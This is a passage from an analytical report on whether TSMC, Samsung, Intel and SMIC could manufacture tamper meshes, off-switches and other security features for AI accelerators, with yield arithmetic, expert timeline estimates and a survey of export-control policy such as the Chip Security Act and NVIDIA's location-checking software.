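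A mesh drawn in existing metal on the back of the die has to wait for TSMC's A16 node. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (2026) points out that TSMC's roadmap now shows A16 in 2027. 周 reconciles this with the earlier date by suggesting that the process is ready in 2026, but volume depends on when customers' products arrive.

Few TSMC customers may want backside power. At the October investor conference, an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether electricity shortages would push more of them towards it. Wei said no, and expected only some AI accelerators to use it. A14, the next main node, keeps the power wires on the front. TSMC (2026) has announced a variant called A12 that moves them to the back, but production starts only in 2029. Most accelerators made by TSMC will therefore probably have bare silicon on the back for the next few years,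 and a mesh there would need its own layer.

Antifuse memory is further along. eMemory has qualified its product up to N3P. If its N2 version follows the node by about a year, as usual, it would be due around the end of 2026.

TSMC says N2's defect density is falling faster than N3's did, but the comparison comes without an absolute figure. It is more specific about packaging. It makes CoWoS packages 5.5 times as large as the largest area a lithography tool can print, and claims a yield above 98%. If that figure covers the whole package, it is much better than the 80% in the earlier cost calculation:

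- money spent on each package that reaches an added last step: $3,800 ÷ 0.98 + $1,100 = $4,980
- cost of losing 1% of packages at that step: $4,980 × (1 ÷ 0.99 − 1) = $50 per good accelerator, compared with $59 before

The loss costs a little less, but it would raise the plant's scrap rate from 2% to 3%. A packaging manager would find that hard to accept for a feature that doesn't make the chip faster.

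TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five 2-nanometre factories are entering production in 2026. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by 70% a year until 2028, which would nearly triple it, and its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. The company has about 25 construction projects under way. This expansion may not leave room for experiments, because the engineers who could develop a tamper layer are probably the same ones who have to get these factories running.

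TSMC has adapted a process for a single customer before. NVIDIA described the 12FFN process used for its 2017 Volta chips, and later the 4N process used for the H100, as customised for NVIDIA. Neither company has explained the changes in detail, but they probably involved transistors and design rules, since a new material would have put other customers' wafers at risk. The precedent therefore suggests that TSMC might add a mesh made from a metal it already uses, but gives little reason to expect it to accept nanothermite.

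Extra income would not persuade TSMC. Suppose it charged 5% more for each of the roughly 200,000 wafers behind the Blackwell generation:

- 200,000 × $17,000 × 0.05 = $170 million

The surcharge for a whole generation of accelerators would be less than 0.4% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $46.7 billion. TSMC would more likely add the layer because NVIDIA insisted or a government required it than for the extra revenue.

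TSMC also insists on running its own factories. It is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan in Texas. 张 reports that Wei said various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC must operate the plant. If parties to an AI agreement wanted an international body to carry out the security step, that body would probably have to work in a separate building, on wafers TSMC had already finished.

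### Samsung

Samsung already makes accelerators for smaller designers, such as Groq and the Korean start-up Rebellions, on its 4-nanometre process. It first used its 2-nanometre process for its own phone processor, the Exynos 2600. Tesla is the first big AI customer at that node. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn in July 2026 that Tesla's AI5, a self-driving chip, had taped out for production in Taylor, Texas. He deleted the post after the press noticed it. A tape-out of this size suggests that Samsung's 2-nanometre design kit is good enough for commercial products.

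A foundry with idle machines and few customers has good reasons to make a special layer. Samsung was in that position until recently, but its 4-nanometre line in Pyeongtaek has been full since late 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), and Samsung has raised prices there by 10 to 15% for American and Chinese customers. 조 reports that customers had in effect reserved the 2-nanometre capacity of Samsung's first factory in Taylor before it opened. Industry sources claim that AMD has taken most of the second Taylor factory, due in 2030, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'den Samsung'a büyük sipariş*, but Samsung has not confirmed this.

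Samsung still needs to prove itself, since it lost Qualcomm's latest phone processors to TSMC. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Tesla's delivery schedule and possible orders from Broadcom depend on yields at Samsung's Taylor fab. Samsung would probably be more receptive than TSMC to a large new customer asking for a governance feature, but in 2027 it has little room for a new layer that makes ordinary faults harder to find.

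Samsung's SF2 yield is uncertain. 聯合新聞網's *三星2奈米良率傳逼近60%！喊晶圓代工客戶數2029年前翻四倍 攻AI與HPC* (2026) relays a Korean report of 29 September that the yield had risen from the mid-50s to nearly 60%. Digitimes published the same figure on the same day, so the two reports may share a source. CNews gives a more recent figure of about 80% without citing a source.

The difference between 60% and 80% yield matters much more for an accelerator than for a phone processor. Suppose both figures refer to a phone processor of 1 square centimetre. Under the Poisson model, a die with eight times the area has that yield raised to the eighth power, which gives about 2% and 17%. If 60% of the large die consists of cores that the maker can switch off when defective, the exponent is 3.2 and the yields are about 20% and 49%.

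| Yield of the phone processor | Large die without faults | Large die with faulty cores switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 19% |
| 80% | 17% | 49% |

At the lower figure, each sellable accelerator die would require about two and a half times as much silicon as at the higher one. Real defects cluster, so actual yields for large dies should be somewhat higher. Even so, the uncertainty about Samsung's basic process is far larger than the 3.9% loss a mesh might cause.

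Samsung has two advantages. It has moved magnetic memory to smaller nodes than TSMC has, so its engineers have more recent practice at adding a difficult material to an advanced chip. It also makes memory stacks. Each stack sits on a base die that contains logic, and Samsung makes some of these base dies on its own 4-nanometre process. Petrie and Aarne's option of putting a guarantee processor inside the memory stack would be easier to arrange at Samsung, because it is both the foundry and the memory manufacturer.

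The idea may become more practical because, according to DonanımHaber, NVIDIA is developing a type of memory that moves the memory controller from the accelerator to the base die, which would then handle every request for data. But NVIDIA reportedly wants TSMC to make these base dies for Samsung and its two rivals. An accelerator maker can also buy from any of the three memory makers, so either all three would have to include the guarantee processor or the accelerator would have to reject memory that lacks it.

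### Intel

Intel makes its own PC and server processors on its 18A process. No widely used AI accelerator is made on 18A yet, and TSMC made Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator. On 18 November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that 18A had its first outside customer, but did not name the company. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that the customer will use an improved version called 18A-P.

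Intel's 18A is attractive for a tamper layer because a designer could try a mesh in its backside metal today, without waiting for TSMC's A16 to reach volume production.

Intel can still adjust the layers of its next node, 14A, without disturbing finished designs, until the design kit reaches version 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* gives the first quarter of 2027 for version 1.0, the second half of 2027 for risk production of Intel's own chips, and 2028 for volume production. Nobody has specified a tamper mesh precisely enough to include it before version 1.0, so on 14A it would probably be a later add-on.

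Intel has reported progress on its yields without disclosing the yields themselves. In November 2025, an Intel vice president said yields of its first 18A processor were improving at the industry's usual rate of about 7% a month, as quoted in HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* (2025). If he meant 7% of the current yield, the yield would double in about ten months, but the starting figure is unknown. In August 2026, the finance chief, David Zinsner, said 14A's defects were falling faster than on any Intel node since 22 nanometres, according to IBTimes Australia's *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026). That is encouraging, though factories now detect defects differently than they did fifteen years ago.

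Zinsner was franker earlier in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that he spoke of "a lot of volatility", with some wafers yielding far less than others, and that Intel expected 18A to reach normal industry yields only in 2027. Such variation would make it hard to measure a new layer's effect on yield. In the earlier example, the mesh lowers the yield of a large die from 44.9% to 43.2%. If wafers differ only by chance, engineers need about 95 wafers with the mesh and 95 without to detect this drop at 95% confidence. If wafer yields also vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they need about 340 of each.

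Intel also has little spare capacity. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) notes that the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. It still needs customers, though. Tan had considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products, but he and other managers now meet potential 14A customers every week. Whoever places the first large order for 14A will have more influence over the process than a similar customer would have at TSMC.

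Packaging may be Intel's best offer. Its expanded deal with Microsoft uses its EMIB bridge technology. According to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), TSMC's Wei concedes that competitors' packaging is sometimes attractive on cost, but says CoWoS is still customers' first choice. An accelerator designer could buy dies from TSMC and have Intel add a security chiplet or a sealed lid in the United States. The American government could supervise that step much more easily than one in Taiwan.

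### What the American defence programmes buy

The US Department of Defense has tried for more than twenty years to get advanced chips it can trust. Its experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can make foundries meet special requirements.

In 2004, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency signed a contract with IBM to start the Trusted Foundry Program, which guaranteed them access to a cleared American factory. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) reports that IBM decided in 2014 to sell its chip business to foreign-owned GlobalFoundries, and that the sale voided the security clearances of both IBM factories. GlobalFoundries promised to continue the service until at least 2018. By 2016, a DARPA speaker was telling an Air Force workshop that the era of the trusted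 foundry was over for advanced processes.

The underlying problem was that a leading foundry makes money by producing very large numbers of a few designs, while the military needs small numbers of many. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that the department is badly placed to make demands and has to give up some of its traditional security controls. The report argues that as long as foreign companies lead, the department can have a trusted chip or the most advanced one, but "it cannot have both in the same chip."

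The newer programmes use commercial production lines. RAMP began in 2020 to show that the military could obtain advanced chips securely without a closed factory or process. Its successor, RAMP-C, funds work on Intel's 18A process. Boeing and Northrop Grumman have developed test chips under it with ordinary commercial design tools, and earlier participants included NVIDIA, Qualcomm, IBM and Microsoft. A related programme, SHIP, covers packaging of prototypes. The funding pays for early access, design support and test chips on the process that Intel sells to everyone, but not for an extra layer, which would defeat the purpose of sharing a commercial line.

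Secure Enclave is larger and less transparent. Under it, the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in September 2024 to expand trusted production of advanced chips for government use. The announcement mentioned no special material or process step, and the programme's stated aim concerns who makes the chips and under what supervision. Such a step could still exist, because much of the programme is not public. Since August 2025 the government has also owned about a tenth of Intel, which gives it some influence it lacks at TSMC and Samsung.

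GlobalFoundries made a 14-nanometre process for one customer, IBM, which used it for mainframe and server processors. The process had 17 metal layers and dense memory built into deep trenches in the silicon. IBM had paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its factories, where engineers had made similar memory for years. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge nodes, and IBM moved its next processors to Samsung and did without the trench memory. A customer with enough money can get its own process, but it may lose it if the foundry changes its plans.

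An AI agreement should avoid the Pentagon's problem of ordering too few chips. TSMC is building new factories partly to make accelerators, and at least 4.5 million Blackwell chips is a far larger order than a few thousand radar processors. This advantage disappears if only government buyers or exported chips need the mesh. The buyer of a special run of 20,000 accelerators would be in nearly the same position as the Pentagon. Rapidus might suit such small runs better, because it processes every wafer individually and wants specialised customers, but it has not yet begun volume production.

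### SMIC

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7-nanometre-class logic in volume, so it is the only domestic source of silicon for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and those of its rival Cambricon (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). The best evidence about its newer process, N+3, comes from teardowns of finished chips, which don't reveal yield. Shilov (2026) reports in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 but remains well behind 18A, and does not match modern nodes in speed or efficiency.

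SMIC has to work without EUV lithography, which prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best machines SMIC can use print with 193-nanometre light. To make lines finer than this light allows in one exposure, SMIC splits the pattern of one layer among several passes. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, note that EUV needs fewer steps and therefore leaves fewer chances for error.

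A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose ten layers each need three more passes than they would with EUV, and each pass adds 0.00125 defects per square centimetre, the average for a mask layer in the earlier example:

- added defects: 10 × 3 × 0.00125 = 0.0375 per square centimetre
- share of large dies that survive them: exp(−8 × 0.0375) = 74%

SMIC would lose about a quarter of the large dies that the same factory could sell if it had EUV. This estimate excludes losses from misalignment between passes, which can be greater than losses from particles. At 1 to 1.5 days each, the 30 passes would also add 30 to 45 days to each wafer's time in the factory, so engineers would take longer to learn from each correction.

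SMIC does not publish its yield at these nodes. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the yield of Huawei's newest Ascend chips was close to 40%, double that of a year earlier. That figure is old and may be a poor guide to yield at N+3.

None of this prevents SMIC from making a tamper mesh. The mesh's wires can be hundreds of nanometres wide, and an older lithography machine can print them in one pass. The tools for depositing and etching ordinary metal are also much easier to get than EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it has never been allowed to deliver to China. China has reportedly begun mass production of its own 193-nanometre immersion machines. These could help SMIC expand, but SMIC would still need the extra passes.

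Capacity is a more serious obstacle. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it could not fully meet demand. That percentage covers all its nodes, so the lines for accelerators could be fuller or emptier. In November, Zhao described an industry view that there would be a severe shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

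Other companies do most of the packaging. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and the packaging company JCET founded in 2014, offers silicon interposers similar in principle to those in CoWoS. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics also work on advanced packages. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two large dies with memory stacks, so these suppliers should be able to add a small security chiplet.

Huawei says it can already mass-produce chips with logic dies bonded on top of each other. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that the company's Kirin 9050 phone processor is in mass production, and Pravda.ru's *Плоский кремний отбрасывают в прошлое* describes a Huawei phone processor design that splits the logic into two bonded layers. If these claims are true, a Chinese supplier could put security circuits on a layer beneath the accelerator's cores. Both accounts rely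 on Huawei's own statements, and a phone processor produces only a small fraction of an accelerator's heat.

In one respect SMIC may be the easiest of the four to direct. It makes its most advanced chips largely for Huawei, the Chinese state is a major shareholder, and neither company has a good alternative to the other. TSMC would have to consider hundreds of other customers before changing a shared line. If Beijing wanted a mesh on every Ascend chip, it would not have to persuade many separate companies, but it would have to accept fewer accelerators during a shortage.

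### Why rivals need the feature from factories on both sides

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs but only TSMC added the agreed mesh and off-switch to its accelerators, Chinese developers could train on Ascend chips, which have neither. In a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the following year, up from 30%. American developers would have little reason to accept restrictions that their Chinese competitors could avoid.

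China could in theory promise to use only foreign accelerators for large models, but it would then depend on chips that its rival designs and can lock. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied. A chip built with a remote lock would give China much stronger grounds for the same suspicion. Each side will probably want to make its own hardware, or at least to inspect samples of the other side's chips down to the transistors.

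The two features don't have to be identical. An American accelerator might carry a mesh on the die while a Chinese one sits in a sealed tray, as long as both sides believe the two are about equally hard to defeat. Differences in performance complicate the comparison. If a Chinese accelerator does a third of the work of an American one, China needs three times as many chips for the same computing power, and each chip needs a mesh and can fail. This would push China towards enclosures that each hold many accelerators.

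If TSMC is ready in 2029 and SMIC in 2031, the chips SMIC makes in between will lack the feature and remain useful for years. The parties could wait for the slower foundry, or use enclosures and inspections for the unprotected chips in the meantime. They would also have to count each factory's output, because a few thousand wafers made without the feature could supply a secret data centre.

Some uses require security features at only one side's foundries. If the United States just wanted to control the accelerators it exports, features at TSMC, Samsung or Intel would be enough. However, a buyer with a domestic alternative could decline chips with these features, and SMIC's growth makes that easier every year.

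In the table below, "available" means that a customer can order the manufacturing today, although someone still has to design the security function. "Plausible with development" means that the foundry or its suppliers already do something similar. The antifuse memory row covers blocks large enough for keys and counters, not the few fuses that most large chips contain. The sealed tray row doesn't depend on the foundry because server makers would build the trays.

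| Level and feature | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: off-switch circuits | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| 2: antifuse memory for keys | Available up to N3P | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development |
| 2: scattered antifuses for self-destruction | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development |
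| 3: mesh in a copy of an existing metal layer | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development |
| 3: nanothermite | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| 4: security chiplet | Available | Available | Available | Available from packaging partners |
| 4: sealed lid with a mesh | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development |
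| 5: sealed tray or rack | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development | Plausible with development |

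## Expert estimates of how long it would take

"Plausible with development" can mean one year or ten. Several researchers have published estimates of how long it would take to add security features to AI chips, but the estimates measure different things, and some repeat an earlier figure.

### One estimate and its descendants

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical work to secure AI chips adequately, above all against tampering. Later authors have built on this estimate. The rest of the report's proposed design, such as a module that checks operating licences, should take only moderate effort, because chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary functions.

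The report considers three settings: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, interprets the report's table of threat levels as giving 4 to 8 years for a fully tamper-proof chip. The shorter range therefore probably applies to the easier settings, in which inspectors can look for traces of tampering. The longer range is the relevant one for a chip that has to disable itself in the hands of a hostile state.

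The newsletter then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips in major data centres, which gives its own forecast of 6 to 12 years. Subtracting a year is hard to justify, because the same article puts the funding for flexHEG projects in November 2024 at about $4 million and finds no active ones by early 2026.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Both figures come from the CNAS estimate by Aarne et al., so this is not an independent estimate. Ansari also draws on a 2024 working paper by Kulp et al. from the research institute RAND, but only for technical matters, such as how a licence could set limits on the H100's existing counters.

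Petrie and Aarne used a different method, although the two reports aren't fully independent because Aarne co-wrote both. They roughly guess that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. They note that NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules, and that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout according to some sources. They then add the 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

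The second part rests on data from Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips in use doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips that existed at the start would provide about one-ninth of the total after 2.7 years and one-twenty-sixth after 3.9. They would still exist, though, and will matter for longer if growth slows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes a similar turnover, with accelerators lasting about three years or upgrades every two.

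Additions to existing hardware should be quicker. Petrie and Aarne expect a tamper-evident enclosure to take 1 to 3 years. They expect a complete system that uses firmware or retrofitted parts to take 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to integrate. If it doesn't, deployment has to wait for the accelerator makers' next designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also gives 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new, more secure chips, it gives 2 to 5 years, including the time until they make up most of the stock. That is very optimistic, because if old chips take at least 2.7 years to lose their importance, 2 years leaves no time to develop the new ones.

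*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, attributes much of the delay in changing the accelerator itself to the fact that the same silicon runs both the AI work and the security feature. A company that wants to tighten the security may therefore have to delay or replace the whole product. One hardware security expert said it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Mistakes are also expensive, because nobody can repair a flaw in finished silicon. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

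Devices outside the chip avoid most of these delays, and operators can add them to accelerators they already own. They still take time to deploy, because the strongest network taps require new versions of the parts next to the accelerator, and precise monitoring could require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

### Building a schedule stage by stage

None of these ranges comes with separate figures for the design kit, wafer fabrication, qualification or ramp. The manufacturing record supplies rough lengths for most of these stages. The largest gap is the time a foundry needs to develop a mesh in a familiar metal, which depends on how many attempts its engineers make:

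- short loops, until the mesh prints without breaks: 2 months in the low case, 4 in the high case
- full wafers in cycles of 150 days: 2 cycles (10 months) or 4 (20 months)
- qualification lots, with 4 months of processing and 1.5 of testing: once (5.5 months) or twice (11 months)
- total: 17.5 or 35 months

The cycle lengths come from published figures, but the number of cycles is an assumption. The estimates for the other stages are based on typical design time, wafer processing time, JEDEC's tests and the time Blackwell took to go from samples to volume production.

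| Stage | Low (months) | High (months) | What the high case adds | Can it overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry development of the mesh | 18 | 35 | More cycles and a failed qualification | Yes, with accelerator design |
| Accelerator design to tape-out | 24 | 36 | A slower design | Yes, with foundry development |
| First wafers and packages | 6 | 12 | A respin | No, because it needs finished masks |
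| Product qualification | 3 | 9 | A failed test and new wafers | Yes, with the ramp, if the buyer accepts the risk |
| Ramp to volume | 6 | 6 | Nothing | Only with qualification |

For a level 1 feature, the foundry has nothing to develop. In the low case, the designer needs 24 months, the first chips take 6, and qualification runs during the 6-month ramp, for a total of 36 months. In the high case, everything after tape-out happens in sequence:

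- 36 + 12 + 9 + 6 = 63 months, or about 5.3 years

The estimated time begins when the companies start funded work on an agreed specification. Negotiating that specification and having paid experts attack the result would take additional time.

| Level and feature | Low (years) | High (years) | What sets the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: off-switch circuits | 3.0 | 5.3 | A respin and a failed test |
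| 2: antifuse memory for keys | 3.0 | 6.3 | A year's wait for the memory on a new node |
| 3: mesh in a familiar metal | 3.0 | 8.2 | A designer who waits for the finished kit |
| 3: nanothermite | No basis | No basis | No published test chip to start from |
| 4: security chiplet | 3.0 | 5.3 | The lock on the main die |
| 4: sealed lid with a mesh | 1.7 | 4.5 | Four years for earlier packaging steps, plus a change to the die |
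| 5: sealed tray or rack | 1.0 | 3.0 | Petrie and Aarne's estimate |

The mesh has the same low estimate as the off-switch because the foundry can develop it while the designer works on the accelerator. This requires the designer to start with an immature kit. Waiting for version 1.0 adds the foundry's full 35 months to the 63 months for the chip. The range for this feature therefore depends more on how much risk the designer accepts than on how difficult the metal layer is.

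The low figure for the sealed lid, 1.7 years, assumes a year of development, two months of assembly, and six months for qualification and ramp together. It is optimistic, because a year is the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's range for developing a data-centre enclosure, which is simpler than the lid. The last row repeats their estimate, so it isn't an independent check.

Nanothermite has no first test chip to count from, and TSMC's magnetic memory still took eleven years after its own.

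### How the totals compare

| Source | Until the feature ships (years) | Until old chips matter little (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule above, off-switch | 3.0–5.3 | 2.7–3.9 | 5.7–9.2 |
| Schedule above, mesh on the die | 3.0–8.2 | 2.7–3.9 | 5.7–12.1 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 |
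| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Not given separately | Not given separately | 2–5 |

The low published estimates look too short for any feature on the main die. Fabrication and production ramp-up alone take about a year, so Petrie and Aarne's one-year minimum leaves no time to design the feature. One year could be enough for a change to the circuit board, which their range also covers. CNAS's estimate of 18 months would leave six months for design. Even if every designer matched the nine-month design time OpenAI claims for Jalapeño, the first protected chips would take 21 months to reach volume production.

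The upper estimates for ordinary circuits are reasonable. Four years is enough for an off-switch that needs no respin and passes its tests. For a mesh in a new layer, four years is enough only if the foundry and the designer work in parallel from the beginning, and a single failure could use up most of the spare time. The newsletter's estimate of 6 to 12 years is close to the schedule for the mesh, but this is partly a coincidence, because the newsletter is forecasting a chip that withstands state-level attacks, while the schedule covers only making the mesh reliably.

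The enclosure would be faster mainly because it doesn't depend on a tape-out. A failed first design on the die could add most of a year.

### Whether to start with software or with physical protection

Many of these experts want to begin with what current chips can already do. CNAS proposes firmware licences for exported chips first, then tamper-evident hardware, and tamper-proof hardware in later generations. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a firmware-only licence could reach a proof of concept in 3 months and a more robust version in 6. Petrie thought it would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. The figures are rough because the details of the chips aren't public.

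Firmware protections are quick to add, but attackers can bypass some of them. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at the right moment can make some chips accept a false signature. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations, and note that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's lack a separate security module. A firmware licence could stop a smuggler's customer from using a chip for long, but a state that wanted to break it could probably do so.

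Others therefore want work on physical protection to begin immediately. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for research on production-ready devices as soon as possible, so that they exist when states need them. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that proofs based on cryptography alone remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, and that cheap tampering methods undermine security that isn't based in hardware. Ansari adds that hardware rules are easiest to introduce while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this period may be no longer than the development time.

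The growing stock of chips is a reason to add security features early. If computing power doubles every ten months, a ten-month delay doubles the amount of unprotected hardware that would later have to be replaced, retrofitted or monitored under an agreement. Installing a feature early also gives governments the option of using it later, and CNAS notes that they needn't use it as soon as chips contain it.

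The opposing risk is committing to the wrong device. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found little evidence that tamper protection works in practice. It called protecting AI accelerators an unsolved problem, partly because of their cooling and fast connections. If a government ordered a mesh now, millions of chips might have one before anyone had seriously tried to break it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because research costs much less than a mandate. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. They put their whole programme at 42 to more than 90 person-years, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. For comparison, $100 million would buy about 3,000 B200s. Spending it now would hardly slow the work on firmware, and it would settle whether a protected accelerator can withstand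 both data-centre operation and a competent attacker, which is the question that divides the two sides.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their estimate, work that started in April 2025 could have met that date only at the fastest pace. The reported funding was less than half of the smallest budget they proposed.

Commercial demand could make up part of the shortfall. Petrie and Aarne expect AI companies to pay for tamper resistance to stop spies from stealing their models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration. The same enclosure that keeps outsiders away from a company's models may also help enforce an agreement, but someone other than the company would have to control the keys, because an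 agreement has to restrain the chips' owner.

### What governments and industry are adopting

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, objected in March 2026 to mandates for mechanisms it considers unproven. The objection is hard to dispute for tamper layers, because no leading AI chip is known to have one, and chip companies won't pay to prove a feature that no customer orders. CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise companies access to export markets if they build specified security features. That would give companies a reason to test the features before any general mandate.

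The Chip Security Act would require much less than a tamper layer. It would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks for advanced AI chips and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill also orders a study of further safeguards, the provision most likely to lead to physical features.

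The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the move. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

NVIDIA has shown that a location check needs no new manufacturing step. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators must install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software is an open-source program on the customer's servers. It reads operating data from the chips and sends it to a service that NVIDIA runs. On Blackwell and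 Rubin chips it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

NVIDIA's method estimates a chip's location by measuring how long messages take to travel between the chip and the company's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so the check can show that a chip is near a permitted place, as long as the chip's identity is secure.

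NVIDIA introduced the software in 2025, made it generally available in May 2026 and announced the requirement six months later. The software also supports the older Hopper chips, so it covers hardware that companies bought years ago, which a new feature on the die could not do.

NVIDIA's monitoring software does correspondingly little. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that it cannot disable a chip and that smugglers could decline to install the voluntary version. The new requirement closes part of that gap, but NVIDIA has given no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, hasn't disclosed any penalties. The software covers more than 100,000 accelerators, which is a few per cent of the stock at most, since Epoch AI counts at least 4.5 million Blackwell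 chips alone.

For export control, location software checks whether a chip is in the country where its buyer said it would be. It can't detect whether the owner is training a forbidden model there, and an owner who controls the building can interfere with the server that runs the software. Lawmakers and the industry are therefore gaining experience with the cheapest kind of check, while the physical features still have no customer to start the three-year process of adding them to chips.
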